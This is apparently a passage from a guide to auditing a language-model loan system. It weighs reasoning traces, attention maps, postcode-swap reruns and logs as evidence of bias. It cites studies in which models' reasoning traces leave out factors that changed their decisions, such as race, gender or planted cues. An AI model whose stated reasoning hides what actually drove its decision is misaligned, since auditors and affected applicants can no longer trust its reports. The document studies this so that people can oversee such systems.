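| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
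|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for wrong answers, which people accepted equally often with and without a trace. But traces also didn't help people reject wrong answers, which is what the lender's employees are there to do. Arguments for and against worked best, but each group had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

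Readers' impressions of whether a trace was helpful were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

The experiment closest to the lender's case is older. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which could reveal gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each factor contributed to the model's prediction.

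The charts helped people notice the bias when the model used gender directly, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw the charts tended to agree more with the biased predictions. A postcode can also reveal ethnicity indirectly, so a reader might not be alarmed even when a faithful map highlights the postcode. Participants became better at recognising the indirect bias, and made fairer predictions, when the researchers told them that the model was biased and how closely each university was linked to gender. The lender should tell its reviewers which postcodes are closely linked to particular ethnic groups.

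### Three controls for reviewers

An auditor can adapt Yoo's version with evidence from the wrong case to test human reviewers. The auditor prepares 100 closed cases and replaces the trace in 20 of them with another applicant's. Reviewers know that some traces were replaced but not which ones. If they report 12 of the 20 replacements and raise false alarms on 8 of the other 80 cases, their detection rate is 60% and their false alarm rate is 10%. A reviewer who misses most of the replacements is probably not comparing the figures in the trace with those on the form.

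A missed replacement needs a different interpretation when the evidence is a map. A map that highlights income would fit almost any refusal, so even a careful reviewer may not notice that it came from another applicant. If nobody can tell the applicant's own map from someone else's, the map does little to explain this particular refusal.

Another control is to have employees record a verdict before they see the system's recommendation or its explanation. To measure the effect of the trace, the lender can give two groups of employees the same 40 applications, all with recommendations that break its lending policy. Suppose both groups are right on 30 at first, but the group that then sees only the recommendation drops to 26, while the group that also sees the trace drops to 18. In that case, the trace has made employees worse at catching errors. The recorded verdicts would also be better evidence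 than an on-screen warning that the lender has paid attention to automation bias, which the AI Act's oversight rules mention. None of the experiments above tested whether recording a verdict first improves decisions, so the lender would have to measure that too.

Finally, reviewers should write down why each artefact is relevant to the conclusion they cite it for. Yoo's auditor already had instructions to cite only evidence that directly supported its findings, so a second person has to check the reasons. "The postcode turned dark in tests where we knew it had changed the recommendation, and it is almost white here" is a reason, whereas "The postcode is almost white on the map" only describes the picture. The lender's reviewer can't give that reason until someone has run those tests.

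## Deciding how much weight the evidence bears

A trace that doesn't mention the postcode is usually weak evidence that the postcode played no part, though the compliance officer treats it as proof. An auditor can calculate how weak the evidence is.

### What a silent trace is worth

Suppose that before reading the trace, the auditor puts the probability that the postcode influenced this refusal at 20%. Call this p. Call the acknowledgement rate a. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the probability of an influence when the trace acknowledges none:

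P(influence | silence) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)]

The lender's cue test gave a rate of 37.5%, so the result is 0.125/0.925, or 13.5%. In 1,000 such refusals, the postcode would influence 200, and 75 of those traces would mention it while 125 would not. The traces from the other 800 refusals would not mention it either. If an auditor reads one of the 925 traces that don't mention the postcode, there is therefore still a 13.5% chance that the postcode influenced the refusal.

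| Acknowledgement rate | Source of the rate | Probability of influence after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Race and gender in 63 hiring decisions | 20.0% |
| 12.4% | Religion in loan decisions | 18.0% |
| 37.5% | The lender's cue test | 13.5% |
| 90% | A hypothetical, very open model | 2.4% |

The lender's trace doesn't mention the postcode at all, so the auditor could instead use the 60% of influenced traces that at least mentioned the cue. That gives 9.1%, which is still far from proof.

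The calculation assumes that traces never list an influence that was absent. This assumption has little effect on the result for traces that don't list the postcode. If 5% of the traces where the postcode had no influence wrongly listed it, the result would rise from 13.5% to 14.1%.

It also assumes that the test cue behaves like the real factor, which is much more doubtful. The cue was a plainly worded note from a branch employee, whereas a model has to infer what a postcode implies. The first row of the table comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). In one of its hiring scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet gave Black and female candidates a 10% to 11% higher interview rate. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never acknowledged either. By the rule of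 three, the true rate of acknowledgement could be as high as about 5%, but even then, reasoning that left out the factor would lower the auditor's 20% only to 19.2%.

Training can raise how often a model acknowledges one kind of cue while leaving others almost unchanged. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for mentioning an added word or opinion only when it had changed their decision. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. But when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on random words and tested it on opinions, the correlation was only 0.178, and the other model showed no such transfer. A supplier's high acknowledgement rate for notes therefore doesn't show that its rate for postcodes is high.

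At 37.5%, ten traces that don't mention the postcode would reduce the probability to about 0.2%, but only if each rerun has an independent chance of revealing the influence. If the model never writes about postcodes, rerunning it won't reveal their influence.

### When a trace admits an influence

Suppose again that 5% of uninfluenced traces wrongly cite the postcode. Among the 1,000 refusals, 75 traces cite it correctly and 40 cite it wrongly, so an admission raises the probability that the postcode influenced the refusal from 20% to 65%. Silence lowers it only to 14.1%. An admission carries more weight because traces often omit a real influence but seldom include a false one of this kind. Silence carries even less weight if the lender can choose which trace to file, because it can easily find a silent one.

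How often traces invent influences depends on the model. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, treat mentions as a classifier's predictions, with a rate of correct detections and a rate of false alarms. A model that copied the whole application form into every trace would mention every influential field and score 100% on the first rate, but a reader couldn't tell from its mentions which fields mattered. Models also differ widely in how often they mention sensitive attributes. Arcuschin and colleagues report that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The lender should therefore report how often its traces cite the postcode when swapping it changes nothing, alongside the acknowledgement rate. An admission justifies testing the postcode, but the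 test has to determine whether the postcode influenced the decision.

Traces contain useful information about the factors models use. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's decisions with and without its explanations. The explanations corrected 11% to 36.5% of the wrong predictions, and the conclusion was the same for reasoning traces. Siegel and colleagues also found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, but on common-sense tasks that gave the models no incentive to conceal anything. Traces may be less informative about bias. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), Rajwal, Garg and colleagues measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was usually below 0.6.

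### Changing only the postcode

The auditor can test the postcode's effect directly, without relying on what the model writes. The auditor draws 1,000 applications at random from the event log and runs each one three times, twice as submitted and once with only the postcode replaced. Suppose 10 recommendations change between the two identical runs and 60 change with the new postcode.

The difference is 50 recommendations, or 5% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4% to 6.6%. At 20,000 applications a year, that is about 1,000 recommendations. No trace, attention map or saliency map can supply this number, because each describes one run and the test compares the system's outputs under two conditions. A supervisor can also repeat the test without access to the model's internals.

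Repeating the same prompt unchanged is essential. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave models male and female versions of the same résumés and asked for suitable jobs. GPT-4o-mini's top-five lists for the two versions overlapped by only 0.372 on a scale where 1 means identical. Because a model can also give two different lists for the same prompt, this low overlap doesn't by itself show a large effect of gender, so they measured that variation too.

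The auditor also needs to know who loses. Suppose each swap exchanged a postcode where many members of ethnic minorities live for one where few do, or the reverse. Among the 60 changes, the version with the minority-area postcode got the refusal 48 times and the other version 12 times. *McNemar's test* checks whether such a split could easily arise by chance. With b and c for the two counts, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give the formula as:

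χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|48 − 12| − 1)² / 60 = 20.4

If changes in either direction were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The minority-area versions therefore fare worse, by 36 refusals per 1,000 applications. A split of 30 to 30 would give a value near zero and identical refusal rates, even though the postcode had changed 60 recommendations. The report should include both comparisons.

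The 1,000 applications don't establish what happened to the applicant in the file, so the auditor reruns that applicant's own form. If the system recommends refusal in 49 of 50 runs with the real postcode and 48 of 50 with postcodes from other areas, the postcode probably didn't decide this refusal. However, 50 runs of each kind could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. The officer may have been roughly right about the applicant but wrong about the system, and the original file couldn't have shown either.

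### Audits of lending and hiring models

The closest real case to the lender's is an audit of mortgage decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made 8,373 pairs of applications from real ones that US lenders had refused. The two applications in each pair had identical finances but different neighbourhoods. One kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to an ethnic minority. The other used a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income.

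Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, with 54.7% of one version refused and 34.0% of the other. These figures may overstate the gap a lender would see. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a number, which is far more explicit than a postcode, and it contained no credit score, so the models had little other information to use. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

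The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate, so a test of decisions alone would have found almost no difference. But when it refused both versions of an application, it gave different reasons. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited "Other" in 51.3% of refusals, compared with 7.7% for the matching White neighbourhoods. An applicant can't correct or contest "Other". Another model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained none. An auditor of the lender should therefore also compare the reasons given when both versions are refused.

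Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but asking the model to act as a fair-lending examiner raised it to 14.1. A prompt that forbids using the postcode is evidence of the lender's good intentions, but the lender still has to test whether it works.

A lender can't rely on a reassuring hiring audit of its model, because results from one task may not apply to another. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the candidate's name. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 percentage points, the largest gap in that direction, yet the same model treated minority neighbourhoods worst in the mortgage audit. The two audits used different cues, prompts and decisions, and any of these could explain the reversal.

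The lender also can't rely on last year's audit if the model has changed, because bias can differ between models. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. The lender should repeat the postcode test whenever the model changes.

### What the postcode test can miss

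The postcode matters mainly as a stand-in for ethnicity. In the United States, *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) calls the zip code "a strong proxy for race".

Swapping the postcode leaves every other proxy in place. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, so the college alone was enough to produce a racial gap. On a loan form, the employer's address could also be a proxy. The auditor can swap all the fields that reveal the neighbourhood at once, then swap them one at a time to find out which matter. Keita and colleagues show why the second step is needed. Models estimated higher salaries for male versions of résumés, but the versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in names and pronouns. In a separate test, names, honorifics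 and pronouns accounted for only about a third to three fifths of the gap where their effect was detectable.

Some swaps produce applications that no real person would submit. A rent of €850 may be normal in one postcode and impossible in another, and the model may react to the mismatch. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this problem by matching neighbourhoods closely, but they had to drop about 53% of the eligible applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in Texas. An auditor who uses only realistic swaps should report which applicants the test left out.

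The test also has to use the lender's real prompt and software. Karvonen and Marks found a racial gap of about 2% for Mistral Small 24B with a simple hiring prompt, and 11% when the prompt included a company's name, location and description of its culture. For some models, asking for reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) therefore tests its hiring prompts both with and without a written rationale.

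A clean result is evidence only about the factor the auditor changed. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) finds that 29 models generally favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. An auditor who tested only race and gender would have missed the disability penalty.

Even a clear effect isn't automatically unlawful. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave the user to judge whether the factor behind it is legitimate. The lender could no longer deny using the postcode, but it could try to justify doing so.

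### Logs, group statistics and reruns

Execution logs are the best evidence of what happened. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes that even the shortest log entry contain a timestamp, a sequence number, a hash, the output and whether a person overrode it. Riskier decisions would get fuller entries, and each entry would record the level of detail that applied, so an auditor could distinguish a deliberately short entry from one with missing data.

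Logs of tool calls can also give the auditor reason to investigate the postcode's influence, for example by showing that the system fetched default rates for the applicant's neighbourhood, though they don't show that the model used those rates. Logs of checks can prove more. If an ordinary program compares the applicant's monthly surplus with the lender's minimum, its code and log entry together establish that the check ran and what the result was.

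Statistics by group help test the claims about discrimination and correctness. According to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants for a common type of home loan in 2023. A gap like this includes the effect of every proxy, so it can reveal a problem that a postcode swap misses. It doesn't isolate the cause, because the groups' finances also differ. If the swap changes nothing but refusal rates still differ greatly by group among applicants with similar finances, the lender should look for another proxy.

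The best evidence that income contributed to the refusal comes from the auditor rerunning the system with different incomes. Suppose the system recommends refusal in 49 of 50 runs at an income of €1,900 and in 4 of 50 at €2,150, with everything else the same. The auditor can then accept that income contributed without relying on the trace.

### Models simple enough to read

A lender could avoid much of this work by using a model that people can understand directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build interpretable ones instead.

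The lender's decision could be a single rule:

approve if income − rent − existing repayments − new instalment ≥ €400

The applicant has €300 left over, so the rule refuses the loan. The formula doesn't include the postcode, so anyone who has the formula and a log showing that the lender's software applied it can conclude that the postcode was not an input to any decision. Rerunning an opaque model could not establish this, however many times it was done.

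Simple models may predict repayment less accurately for some lenders, so a lender should compare both kinds of model on its own past loans before ruling out a simple one. A rule can't read bank statements or letters, but a lender could use a language model to extract the figures and then decide by applying the rule to them. The auditor would then need to test only whether the extracted figures are right and whether they change with the postcode, which is much easier than explaining a whole decision.

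The proxy problem is harder to answer. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst's point that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies for group membership. Income may be one. A reader can see that the rule uses income, but needs group statistics to see whom it excludes. A readable model therefore explains the decision without settling whether it is fair. Still, the lender's decision comes down to three subtractions, and it is hard to see what the lender would gain from a language model that outweighs the loss of such simple proof.

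### The weight of each item

The table grades the evidence for the lender's five claims. "Sufficient" means an auditor could rest the conclusion on the item within the scope tested. "Supporting" means the item adds weight to other evidence, and "lead only" means it suggests what to test next. The grades assume each artefact is authentic. An auditor should read each row separately, because evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* found this for claims about traces.

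| Claim | Reasoning trace | Attention map | Saliency map | Direct tests and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system processed the application and recommended refusal | Supporting: the stored original should match the log | Irrelevant: an analyst can make one at any time | Irrelevant: an analyst can make one at any time | Sufficient: a complete, protected event log |
| Low income contributed | Supporting, if editing the income reasoning changes recommendations; otherwise lead only | Lead only: a large weight can have a small effect | Supporting, if deletion tests confirm the ranking; otherwise lead only | Sufficient: reruns with other incomes |
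| The postcode played no part | Lead only: an admission calls for a test, and silence proves little | Lead only: a dark postcode calls for a test, and a pale one proves little | Supporting, if the method detects planted postcode effects; otherwise lead only | Sufficient for a limit on the effect, never for "no part", unless the decision rule is readable or the postcode and its proxies never reached the model |
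| The employee could understand and override the recommendation | Supporting: it shows what the employee could read | Irrelevant, unless the employee used it | Irrelevant, unless the employee used it | Sufficient: tests with planted wrong recommendations, and evidence that overrides take effect |
| The refusal was correct | Supporting: a reader can check its arithmetic | Irrelevant: it doesn't apply the policy or the law | Irrelevant: it doesn't apply the policy or the law | Sufficient for the policy: a recalculation from verified figures. Supporting for the law: group statistics and swaps |

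### A sample opinion

With the invented results above, an auditor's opinion on the lender's file could read:

> The event log, which matches a copy held outside the lender, establishes that the system recommended refusal and that an employee confirmed it. Reruns showed that low income contributed to the refusal. The system recommended refusal in 49 of 50 reruns at the stated income and in 4 of 50 at €2,150. The auditor does not accept the lender's statement that the postcode played no part. For this applicant, reruns with other postcodes detected no effect but could have missed a small one. Across 1,000 randomly drawn applications, replacing the postcode changed 60 recommendations, compared with 10 when the applications were rerun unchanged, and most of the changes disadvantaged applicants from minority areas. The auditor relied on the event log and these reruns. The reasoning trace did not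 mention the postcode, but the auditor did not rely on this omission because traces mentioned only 37.5% of known influences in a separate test. The auditor also did not rely on the attention map, because the lender could not identify its layers and heads, or on the saliency map, because nobody had tested whether the method detects a known postcode effect. This opinion covers the model version and prompt in use on the date of the refusal. It does not cover other fields that may reveal ethnicity, the employee's ability to override the system, or the lawfulness of the refusal.
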